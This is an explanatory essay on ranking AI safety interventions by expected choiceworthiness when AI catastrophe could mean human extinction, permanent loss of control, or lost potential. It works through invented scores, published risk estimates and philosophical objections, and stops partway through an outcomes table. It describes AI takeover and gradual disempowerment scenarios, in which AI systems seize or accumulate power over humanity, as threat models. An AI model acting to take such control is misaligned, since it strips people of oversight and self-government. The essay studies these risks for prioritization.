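# Ranking AI safety interventions by expected choiceworthiness when the definition of AI catastrophe is uncertain

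## The decision, the three definitions and the method in outline

AI safety interventions are efforts, such as technical research, regulation, treaties and public campaigns, to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Anyone with a limited budget has to rank them, and the ranking depends on how catastrophe is defined. Some people in the field define it as human extinction, some as a permanent loss of human control, and some as a future far worse than it could have been. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is a method from moral philosophy for choosing without first settling that disagreement. Its user gives each view a probability, scores every option under each view, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted total score.

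A funder has money for one of two projects. One is a campaign for a permanent, worldwide ban on advanced AI, with enough surveillance to enforce it. The other, survival research, aims to make AI systems leave humans alive even if those systems end up in control. If the catastrophe is extinction, both projects help, and we assume the ban helps more. If the catastrophe is loss of control, the ban still helps, but survival research does almost nothing, because it matters only once control has been lost. If the catastrophe is a stunted future, the ban may cause it. So even a funder who knew exactly what each project would achieve could be unsure which to fund without knowing which definition to use.

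### The three definitions

Under the extinction definition, the catastrophe is the death of all humans. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) describes one way AI could cause it. People build a machine far more intelligent than themselves and tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) remarks that most discussion of existential risk had until then dealt only with extinction. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so a species that had changed itself beyond recognition would still count. The extinction definition is about human beings, so if they all die and admirable machines carry on, that is still a catastrophe, whatever the machines go on to achieve.

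Under the disempowerment definition, the catastrophe is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not humans survive. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes disenfranchisement, in which humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, from AI systems' illegitimate power over people ("domination") and the loss of people's capacity to build good lives ("incapacitation"). Disenfranchisement is the relevant sense of disempowerment here. A human dictator who keeps AI systems obedient has not disenfranchised humanity in Bales's sense, because a human still decides where civilisation goes. Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is bad.

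Bales has takeover in mind, where AI systems actively seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control without any such seizure. On their account, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without people's labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour, this dependence disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a voice, and a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to competitors that do not. Companies then use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios,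 which assume uninterrupted technological progress. The critique concerns how disempowerment might come about, so the definition holds whether or not the critique is right.

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario of relative disempowerment is especially useful for telling the definitions apart. In it, humans stay rich in absolute terms and the economy booms, but human influence over the economy dwindles towards nothing. Nobody need die, and life need not get worse than it is today. They still count this as an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. Elsewhere they add that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction. Someone who holds the disempowerment definition in its pure form counts the loss of control itself as the catastrophe, whether or not it reduces humanity's potential or leads to extinction.

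Under the potential definition, the catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had, whoever is alive or in charge. The idea goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's 2013 version refers to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" and lists three classes besides extinction: humanity might never reach technological maturity, might reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or might reach it and then ruin its prospects. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents these definitions alongside the one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's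 longterm potential". Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires that most of the potential be gone and very little remain. He also deliberately does not say exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential.

The funder's ban could itself count as an existential catastrophe. Ord writes that if our potential greatly exceeds what civilisation has achieved so far, then locking in the present state is an existential catastrophe, and he gives the example of "an irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress". Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a world government that secures itself with surveillance or mind control and permanently restricts development. A ban on advanced AI alone would give up less than that. How much less depends on how much of the future's value requires advanced AI, which nobody knows.

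### Credence and choiceworthiness

The funder's doubt about which definition to act on is a case of moral uncertainty. The forum post *making decisions under moral uncertainty* distinguishes the empirical question of how likely a nuclear war is to cause extinction from the moral question of whether the wellbeing of future generations matters. More evidence about wars would not answer the moral question.

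*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary. A decision-maker faces a set of options and has some credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each of several moral views. Each view assesses the options by their choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing them. The book allows a view to be a partly specified theory or even a single moral consideration, not only a whole ethical theory such as utilitarianism, so a definition of AI catastrophe can take the place of a theory.

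Credence in a definition is easy to confuse with the probability of the event it describes. A funder with credence 0.6 in the extinction definition thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the right definition to act on. The same funder might put the chance of extinction at 2%. The 2% belongs in the intervention scores, because it affects how much good an intervention does if that definition is right.

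Ordinal scores give only the order of the options. If the ban comes first and survival research second, scores of 2 and 1 represent that order as well as 1,000 and 1 do. Cardinal scores also carry information about the size of the gaps. If doing nothing scores 0 under the extinction definition, survival research 5 and the ban 10, then on a cardinal reading survival research is halfway between doing nothing and the ban. MacAskill and colleagues call cardinal scores interval-scale when the ratios between gaps have meaning but the zero and the size of the unit do not. Temperature in Celsius is an example, since multiplying every reading by 1.8 and adding 32 gives the same temperatures in Fahrenheit. Likewise, if the interval-scale scores CW represent a view, so do k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c.

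### The formula

MEC needs cardinal scores. With n views, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

where pᵢ is the credence in view i, CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that view, and the credences add up to 1. The method recommends whichever option has the highest total.

For now, the funder's example leaves out the disempowerment definition and splits the credence 0.6 to 0.4 between the other two. The scores are invented, and doing nothing scores 0 under both definitions.

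| Option | Extinction definition (credence 0.6) | Potential definition (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 10 | −8 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8 |
| Survival research | 5 | 1 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 |

Survival research ranks first, even though the ban scores higher under the definition in which the funder has more credence. Compared with the ban, survival research scores 5 points lower on the extinction definition (3 after weighting) and 9 points higher on the potential definition (3.6 after weighting).

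### The argument from analogy

The main argument for adding things up in this way is that we already do so when we are unsure of the facts. MacAskill and Ord (2018) set it out in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, and MacAskill and colleagues repeat it in the later book. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of decisions under empirical uncertainty, we weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. We do this whether the uncertain proposition is about biology or finance, and MacAskill and Ord think it would be arbitrary to make moral propositions the one exception.

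One objection to assigning credences to moral theories is that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary, so utilitarianism has no chance of being true in the sense that there is a chance of rain tomorrow. MacAskill and Ord reply that we can reasonably be uncertain about necessary truths. Whether the 1,000th digit of π is a 7 is a matter of necessity, yet someone who has not worked it out should be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is. The book acknowledges that standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every necessary truth, so a formal theory of such credences has to depart from it. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to be unsure of a hard sum already faces the same problem.

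Their stronger argument is that people often cannot tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Sophie is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to put a lot of effort into classifying her doubt before deciding what to eat. Similarly, a funder who is unsure whether a comfortable life under AI rule would be a catastrophe may well be unable to say whether the doubt is about what such a life would be like or about whether control matters for its own sake.

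Intuitions about cases also support weighing the stakes. In one of MacAskill and Ord's examples, a doctor has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets all of it, she lives at a welfare level of 50; if Charlotte does, she lives at 100. If they share it, each lives at 49. The doctor thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Giving the whole vial to either patient therefore has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, while sharing it has 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5. The doctor knows that sharing is slightly wrong on both views, yet it seems to be the only choice that is not reckless.

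Not everyone accepts that moral doubt should affect decisions at all. The philosopher Brian Weatherson imagines Bob, who could stop at an art gallery on his way home. The art would bore him, but he thinks there is a small chance that looking at beautiful things is good for him anyway. He would lose nothing by stopping, so MEC implies that he should go in, but Weatherson sees no mistake in walking past. MacAskill and Ord reply that Bob would lose an hour to boredom. If he instead had two equally long routes home, one of them past great architecture, they think he should take that one. Both sides rely on intuition here, and the reply probably persuades only people who were already inclined to agree.

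MacAskill and Ord apply the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty only where the views' scores are comparable with each other. They also do not insist on simple expected value. If the right way to handle factual uncertainty gives extra weight to bad outcomes, they say, then moral uncertainty calls for the same adjustment.

### Why the sum needs a common unit

Much depends on that last condition. A doctor unsure which disease a patient has can value death and cure on the same scale under either diagnosis. Under moral uncertainty, each view has its own scale, and nothing yet fixes how units on one scale convert to units on another.

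In the funder's table, doubling the scores under the extinction definition gives the ban 20 and survival research 10. On an interval scale these scores are equivalent to the originals, because doing nothing is still at 0 and survival research is still halfway between it and the ban. But the ban now totals 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−8) = 8.8 and survival research 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, so the recommendation switches from survival research to the ban. Any multiplier above 1.2 has this effect. Adding 7 to every score under the potential definition, by contrast, raises each option's total by 2.8 and leaves the order unchanged. The views therefore need a common unit but not a common zero, and MacAskill and colleagues call views that have one unit-comparable. Where no such comparison is possible, expected choiceworthiness is undefined, as MacAskill and Ord accept.

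Asking everyone to score options from 0 to 10 implicitly assumes that the best and worst options are equally far apart on every view, so it does not solve this problem. The doctor's case was easier because Anne's welfare has the same value on both views, which provides a common unit. The common unit is far from obvious when catastrophe is measured by deaths on one view and by lost control on another.

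Before multiplying anything, the funder should therefore resolve any disagreements over definitions that may turn out to be about words or facts. The funder then scores outcomes and, after that, interventions, and Hilary Greaves's survey of definitions of existential catastrophe can help with this. To put the scores on a common scale, the funder should first look to what the definitions agree on. If that fails, the funder can build a scale from the scores themselves, for instance by variance voting, which rescales each definition's scores so that all have the same variance. After computing the totals, the funder should check whether one definition with enormous stakes has determined the ranking. Finally, the funder should compare the result with what simpler or more political rules recommend, such as acting only on the most probable definition, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory,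 or having imagined representatives of the definitions bargain over the budget.

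## Separating disputes about words and facts from disputes about value

Two people can disagree about whether an AI outcome would be a catastrophe because they use the word differently, expect different things to happen, or care about different things. Only disagreements about what to care about need maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). A funder who assigns credences before sorting the disagreements will include factual doubts that belong elsewhere in the analysis, or doubts about wording that agreeing on a definition would remove.

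### The test

The first step is to replace the disputed word, such as "extinction", "doom" or "catastrophe", with a description of who is alive, who makes the decisions and what their lives are like. If both sides then agree about the outcome described, the dispute was verbal. They can choose a meaning for the word without assigning a probability to the claim that "extinction" really means the death of all *Homo sapiens*.

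If they still disagree, the next step is to stipulate the facts. Suppose Ann thinks an AI takeover would be a catastrophe and Ben thinks it would not. We can ask them both whether it would be a catastrophe if the AIs went on to build a civilization full of happy, thoughtful beings, and whether it would be one if the AIs covered the planets in pointless machinery. If Ann and Ben agree on both cases, they disagree only about what the AIs would do, which is an empirical question, even if it is hard to answer. Each of them needs to estimate how likely the outcomes are, and can then use ordinary expected value to calculate a score.

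Any disagreement that remains after the stipulations is about value, and credences in definitions should apply to this disagreement. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario of relative disempowerment, people stay rich but permanently lose their influence over the economy. Ann and Ben could agree on every detail of that world, including how long people live and how they spend their days, and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened.

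Sorting the disputes can change which project ranks first. Suppose the funder cares about loss of control only because it might lead to everyone's death, and thinks that half of all losses of control would. A project that lowers the chance of losing control by 2 percentage points then lowers the chance of extinction by 1 point, which should count toward its score under the extinction definition. If the funder also gives credence to the disempowerment definition because losing control is dangerous, the same danger counts twice. Each unnecessary definition also adds another scale that the funder has to convert to the common unit.

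Some doubts mix fact and value. Whether a world of machines would be worth anything depends partly on whether the machines would be conscious, which is a question of fact even though nobody knows how to check. It also depends on whether anything matters in a world without consciousness, which is a question of value. Asking the two questions separately usually helps. If the funder still cannot say whether their doubt is about fact or value, it is worth computing the ranking once under each interpretation.

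### Human extinction and total extinction

A public debate in March 2025 shows how much of a dispute the test can remove. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, held a debate week on whether extra effort would do more good by lowering the chance of "our extinction" or by raising the value of the future if "we" survive. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life.

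William MacAskill predicted that the word "extinction" would confuse people, and distinguished two meanings. Human extinction is the end of the human lineage, in which he includes descendant species and uploads (human minds running on computers). Total extinction is the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. An AI takeover that killed every human but left a machine civilization behind would be human extinction without total extinction. The same would be true if humans died out and gorillas later evolved to build a civilization.

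The debate's footnote defined extinction as total extinction. Under this definition, most AI safety work counts as improving futures in which "we" survive, because AIs that kill everyone are intelligent life from Earth. Many people who do this work would say they are trying to prevent extinction. Following the footnote, one participant wrote that AI risk deserved the most attention and that it was almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive, "even if all the humans die". Someone with the same priorities who had skipped the footnote would have voted the other way. The two would agree once somebody described the outcome, so their opposite votes would reflect a verbal dispute.

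MacAskill proposed asking about four aims instead:

- making sure that intelligent life has a future at all
- making human-controlled futures better
- making AI-controlled futures better
- making human-controlled futures more likely

He expected more interesting disagreement about which of these came first than about whether the first aim outweighed the other three combined. The funder's survival research belongs mostly under the third aim, because it improves what happens to people once AIs are in control. The permanent ban belongs under the fourth.

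Participants in the debate also gave very different probabilities for this century. One put total extinction at much less than 1%, mainly because it is hard to imagine an AI disaster that even the AIs don't survive. Another gave 1% to 5% for passing a point of no return, at which humans and most other mammals die and no technologically capable species ever evolves again. A third participant thought misaligned superintelligence was about 90% likely to wipe out the biosphere unless the world enforced a moratorium, and counted this as extinction because AI successors would probably be neither alive nor morally important.

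Differences over words and facts could produce that range, so it isn't evidence of a dispute about value. Whether AIs count as "life" is a question about a word. Whether a takeover is likely, whether it would kill everything, and whether the remaining AIs would be conscious are questions of fact. A dispute about value would be over whether human extinction is a catastrophe if conscious, flourishing machines succeed us. The extinction definition implies that it is, and the potential definition implies that it need not be. We can't infer from the three numbers how the people who gave them would answer that question.

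### Probability estimates by definition

The same confusion affects published estimates of AI risk, which people often quote under the single label "p(doom)". The scores should include such probabilities, but the funder must first match each one to the right definition.

In 2023 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published separate probability estimates for several overlapping outcomes. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. The 46% consists of the 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death without a takeover (from more destructive wars, for example), and 15 for other failures such as a permanent dystopia. The 20% consists of those same 9 points and another 11 for takeovers that kill most people,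 so about half of his takeover probability involved no mass death within the ten years.

Christiano warned that he would give different numbers on different days, and that readers should treat the figures as having half a significant figure. The estimates are old, but the way he divided the outcomes is still useful. The 22% is relevant to scores under the disempowerment definition. By "most humans" he meant more than half, so the 20% is only an upper limit on extinction within those ten years. The 46% is the closest of the three to the potential definition, but it may be too high for that purpose because it includes every takeover. Christiano wrote that a takeover might not be an objectively terrible future, though he thought it "pretty bad" in expectation. Someone who holds the potential definition should count only the takeovers that destroy most of the future's value.

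These distinctions tend to get lost when people repeat the numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes Christiano's 46% in a list that it introduces with a figure for extinction risk, but his figure for mass death is 20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does point out that people use "doom" to mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but it does not specify which meaning applies to each name in the list.

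Something similar happened in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano may well also believe the headline's claim about extinction, but the quotation supports only a claim about disempowerment.

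Other recent statements are specifically about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes a series of video interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and acknowledge that the group is unrepresentative, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such views are among insiders.

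Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has estimated a probability of about 12% for "doom" and at least 9% for extinction by 2050.

| Who and when | Outcome | Probability | Definition it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | Extinction (upper limit) |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22% | Disempowerment |
| Christiano, 2023 | Future irreversibly messed up within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | Potential (roughly) |
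| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% | Extinction |
| Irving, 2026 | Human extinction | About 50% | Extinction |
| Nanda, 2026 | Human extinction | At least 10% | Extinction |
| Buterin | Human extinction by 2050 | At least 9% | Extinction |
| Buterin | "Doom" | About 12% | Unclear |

Anyone who gives separate figures also reveals how much the choice of definition matters to them. On Buterin's numbers, at least three quarters of doom is extinction by 2050, so switching from the extinction definition to a broader one would change little about which events he wants to prevent. On Christiano's numbers, mass death makes up at most 20 of the 46 percentage points he assigns to a ruined future, so more than half of that probability involves no such deaths. A funder who shares Christiano's expectations therefore has much more reason to worry about the definition than one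 who shares Buterin's.

### How the largest survey words its question

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, and its main question does not separate the definitions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the 2023 wording, which asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

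In the newest round, AI Impacts again asked about extinction and disempowerment together. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the general question. Across that question and two variants of it, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. The survey went to 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth replied. Its designers think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the sample was drawn from.

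A funder cannot split the 10% between the extinction and disempowerment definitions, because a researcher who expects AIs to kill everyone and one who expects them to rule over a healthy human population might both answer 10%. Because of the word "similarly", respondents also have to decide which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction before they give a probability, and that is partly a judgement of value. Suppose two researchers both give comfortable, permanent AI rule a 20% chance and extinction a 2% chance. If one regards such rule as comparable to extinction and the other does not, the first should answer 22% and the second 2%, even though they agree on how likely each outcome is.

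The wording of a question can also change how people answer it. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues found that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that this framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. Perhaps it does, but a less suggestive question would be no more useful here if it still combined the two outcomes.

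Later studies have reused the combined question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models the question, and notes that human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. At the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a self-selected audience gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version before the talks began. To score interventions, the funder would do better to use estimates that each cover one outcome, even if they come from fewer people, and to treat the survey median as a rough check on the sum of those estimates.

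### Setting credences over what remains

After setting aside disputes about words and facts, the funder can look at outcomes that still count as catastrophes under some definitions but not others. Three such outcomes are enough to tell our definitions apart.

| Stipulated outcome | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Potential definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans die, and AI successors achieve most of what the future could have held | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
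| Humans live well under permanent AI rule, and civilization achieves most of what it could | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Humans stay alive and in charge, but settle permanently for a tiny fraction of what was possible | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |

The arguments to weigh are about cases such as good lives under permanent AI rule. Many people object to colonial rule even where the colony prospers, which suggests that self-government matters for its own sake. On the other side, hardly anyone today has a noticeable say in where civilization is going, and most people do not think this ruins their lives. The test also reveals a weakness in the colonial comparison. We may object to colonial rulers largely because we suspect they will not stay kind. The example stipulates that the AI rulers will, but we may not intuitively believe it.

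The case of humans who settle for very little depends on whether it is bad for good lives never to begin. If it is, the loss could be vast, but if an outcome can be bad only by being bad for somebody, it is much less clear who is harmed. In the case of the successful machines, the dispute is between loyalty to our own species and the idea that what we value about people is not specific to humans.

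Expert disagreement should also move the funder's credences, but only if it remains after the test. A machine-learning researcher knows more than most people about whether a takeover is likely, but has no special authority on whether a comfortable one would be a catastrophe. Votes in the 2025 debate are poor evidence about values because an unknown share of the voters had misread the prompt. But when careful people agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about how bad it is, it is hard to justify a credence close to 1 in either view.

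There are fewer surveys of how bad people think extinction would be than of how likely they think it is. The most useful is *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which had 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States and adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people second, and one that kills everyone last then said which step down was worse. Parfit thought the step to extinction was far worse. In the basic version, only about 23% of participants agreed with him.

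Participants' answers depended on how the catastrophe was described. About 44% judged the final step worse when the victims were zebras, and about 47% did so when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. When participants learned that survivors would go on to build a very good future, the figure rose to about 77%. Much of the apparent disagreement with Parfit therefore came from what people were picturing, which by the standard of the test is not a disagreement about value. Participants focused on the deaths and considered the lost future mainly when the description drew attention to it. The study did not cover loss of control, so it doesn't help with the disempowerment definition. Popular opinion is also at best modest evidence about what is worth preventing.

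Questions about people's worries are even less helpful. Portfolio cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone could name a different concern because extinction seems unlikely, because other harms seem closer, or because extinction does not seem uniquely bad.

The funder can at least work out how precise its credences need to be, even though no formula derives them from these considerations. In the earlier table, let p be the credence in the extinction definition and 1 − p the credence in the potential definition. The ban then totals 10p − 8(1 − p), or 18p − 8, and survival research totals 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. The ban beats survival research only if p is above 9/14, about 0.64, and it does worse than doing nothing if p is below 4/9, about 0.44.

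The funder's credence of 0.6 is close to the upper threshold, so its source matters. Suppose the funder realizes they had been assuming that a world without humans would contain nothing of value. After imagining flourishing machine successors, they find the extinction definition less convincing and lower their credence to 0.4. The assumption about an empty world is a prediction, so it belongs in the scores under the potential definition. If those scores already reflected it, the ban now totals 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−8) = −0.8, and survival research 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. The change in credence alone has moved the ban from a close second to worse than doing nothing.

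### Should doubts about value affect the decision at all?

Several philosophers think the funder should not weigh the definitions by credence. On their view, what you ought to do depends on your evidence about the facts and on which moral view is true, not on how likely you think each moral view is. If the potential definition is correct, the funder ought to act on it, even with 0.6 credence in a rival definition.

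Elizabeth Harman has defended a version of this position, which she calls actualism. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, sets out her arguments and replies to them. In one of her cases, a father comes to suspect that driving is incompatible with the proper role of women, so he refuses to teach his daughter to drive. If rightness depends on our moral credences, there is apparently a sense in which he acts rightly. Harman denies that there is any interesting sense in which he does. She also argues that subjective rightness (rightness in light of your own position) cannot depend on moral beliefs, because doing what is subjectively right excuses you from blame and false moral beliefs do not.

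Harman also presents a dilemma about whether the relevant "ought" takes account of everything a person believes or only their moral beliefs. Suppose it takes account of everything. If Mary believes that a bad way of reasoning is a good one, her belief does not make it good, and she still should not accept its conclusions. Similarly, believing that something is a moral reason does not make it one. Now suppose the "ought" takes account only of moral beliefs. Nora knows that scientists agree the Earth is far more than 6,000 years old, and that Tom says it is only 6,000. We can ask what she ought to believe if she considers only what Tom says, but the question is pointless. Harman thinks it is equally pointless to ask what someone ought to do relative to their moral beliefs alone.

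Brian Weatherson objects to hedging between moral theories because it seems to reflect a concern with doing the right thing as such, whatever that turns out to be. He argues that a good person cares instead about particular things, such as other people's welfare. Brian Hedden doubts that anyone could formulate a satisfactory rule for hedging, since it would have to compare stakes across theories that may share no scale and represent theories that do not naturally assign numbers.

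Sepielli answers Harman with an account of trying. He wants to do what there is most reason to do, but when he does not know what that is, he cannot follow an instruction to do it. He can only make his best try, and which try is best depends on how likely the various moral claims are. Actualism gives an uncertain person no guidance. The "ought" that depends on moral probabilities is therefore worth having, unlike the one that depends only on what Tom says, because people need it in order to act. Sepielli adds that when his critics face a serious moral doubt of their own, they presumably also consider how likely each view is and try to take that into account sensibly.

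He answers the case of the father by saying that the relevant probabilities are epistemic, the kind we state when we say "there's a slight chance that it will rain", rather than descriptions of the person's state of mind. The father is fairly confident in his view about women, but the probability that it is true is roughly zero, so the theory does not justify his refusal. The funder therefore needs better support for a credence in a definition than a strong feeling.

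A critic might say, with some justification, that we should not rely too much on this part of the reply. Sepielli acknowledges that when he calls the probability zero, he is expressing his own credence. The father would give a different figure just as sincerely, and his refusal would still seem to him like his best try.

Sepielli concedes more about Mary. He separates what is right given the true moral theory and the agent's factual beliefs from what is right given the probabilities of moral theories, and holds that no overall verdict combines the two. He does not think this leaves anyone torn, because someone certain of a moral theory will follow it, while someone uncertain cannot follow "whichever theory is true" and has to go by the probabilities. Read this way, MEC can identify the funder's best try but does not guarantee that the funder does what the true view requires.

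Weatherson's point about motives seems weaker in the funder's case. A person can care directly about people staying alive, people governing themselves and how good the future is, while being unsure how much each matters. Weighing these does not require caring about rightness in the abstract. Hedden's doubts are harder to dismiss, because finding a common scale is difficult, but they count more against particular hedging rules than against the need for some rule.

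The funder may also be unsure about MEC itself. If uncertainty about definitions calls for a rule, uncertainty about rules seems to call for another rule, and so on without end. Sepielli replies that people can become sure of what to do without becoming sure of any theory. He imagines being slightly more confident in a moral theory that favours option A than in one that favours B, although more is at stake according to the theory favouring B. He would choose A if he acted on the most probable theory and B if he hedged, and he is far more confident in hedging. Suppose his credence is 0.8 in hedging and 0.2 in the other rule, and each rule assigns 10 to the option it recommends and −10 to the other. If he acts on the more probable rule, he chooses B. If he hedges between the rules, he also chooses B, because it scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 and A scores −6.

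The two routes agree here partly because Sepielli assumes that the same amount is at stake under both rules. He also admits that agreement is harder with more options and more rules. Even then, he suggests, a couple of options might rank above all the others under every rule, which would be enough for the funder to reject some projects.

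## Scoring outcomes and interventions under each definition

Each of the three definitions classifies an outcome only as a catastrophe or not, but MEC requires a numerical score for each outcome. For example, a future with 5% of the value it could have had and one with 40% are both catastrophes under the potential definition, because most of the value is lost in each. A funder who recorded only this classification would see no reason to pay for a project that moved the world from the first future to the second, even though the second is eight times as valuable.

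### From a threshold to an amount

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines a series of candidate definitions, and the later ones already include the quantity the funder needs. The simplest is the extinction of the human species. Greaves rejects it because humanity must die out eventually, if only in the heat death of the universe, and because our descendants evolving into a new species would not be a catastrophe. She revises it to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This still leaves out futures that seem about as bad, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds.

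Greaves therefore defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. An event is then a catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of that value. Because this definition relies on the difference in value between two futures, it doesn't require an absolute zero point, which suits the interval scales that MEC uses.

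On this version, people living under a new world dictatorship could not know whether it was a catastrophe until they knew whether it would last. Greaves's next candidate replaces value with expected value. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

EV(now) − EV(given C) > α × [EV(now) − EV(given immediate, painless extinction)]

where α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The definition she finally prefers adds that the loss must be permanent.

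Bostrom and Ord define catastrophe by lost potential instead, and Greaves asks what potential could be. If it is the value of the best future that remains possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would destroy almost none of it, because the best future is still possible. If it is the expected value of the future assuming humanity acts as well as it can, the dictatorship would again not count as a catastrophe, because people acting at their best would not stay under one. Greaves concludes that potential, best understood, is expected value. She does not claim that the argument is conclusive, but it lets the funder score outcomes under the potential definition by the expected fraction of the future's possible value.

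MEC uses only the left-hand side of her formula, the drop in expected value. The threshold α only determines whether that drop counts as a catastrophe.

Counting catastrophes would still be good enough if nearly every possible future were either excellent or almost worthless. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), written by MacAskill and Guive Assadi for the research group Forethought, describes a case where the rule fails. Terrorists with bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. Under Maxipok, the government is the better option, even though it lowers expected value from 0.99V to 0.95V, where V is the value of a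 future with neither extinction nor the government.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures are all-or-nothing, since an immortal dictator, for example, could steer society to almost any point between the worst and the best. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds a weaker claim more plausible, namely that most lock-ins that could divert us from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of their value. If that is right, yes-or-no scores are a fair approximation in most cases, but the funder still has to estimate how much value would remain to find the exceptions.

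### Five outcomes and their scores

The funder's example now needs outcomes as well as options. The numbers from here on replace those in the earlier two-project table. They are also invented, chosen to make the definitions conflict and keep the arithmetic short, and are not forecasts.

| Outcome | Chance if the funder does nothing | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Potential definition |
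|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing human future | 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre human future | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Humans alive under AI rule | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Humans extinct, valuable AI successors | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
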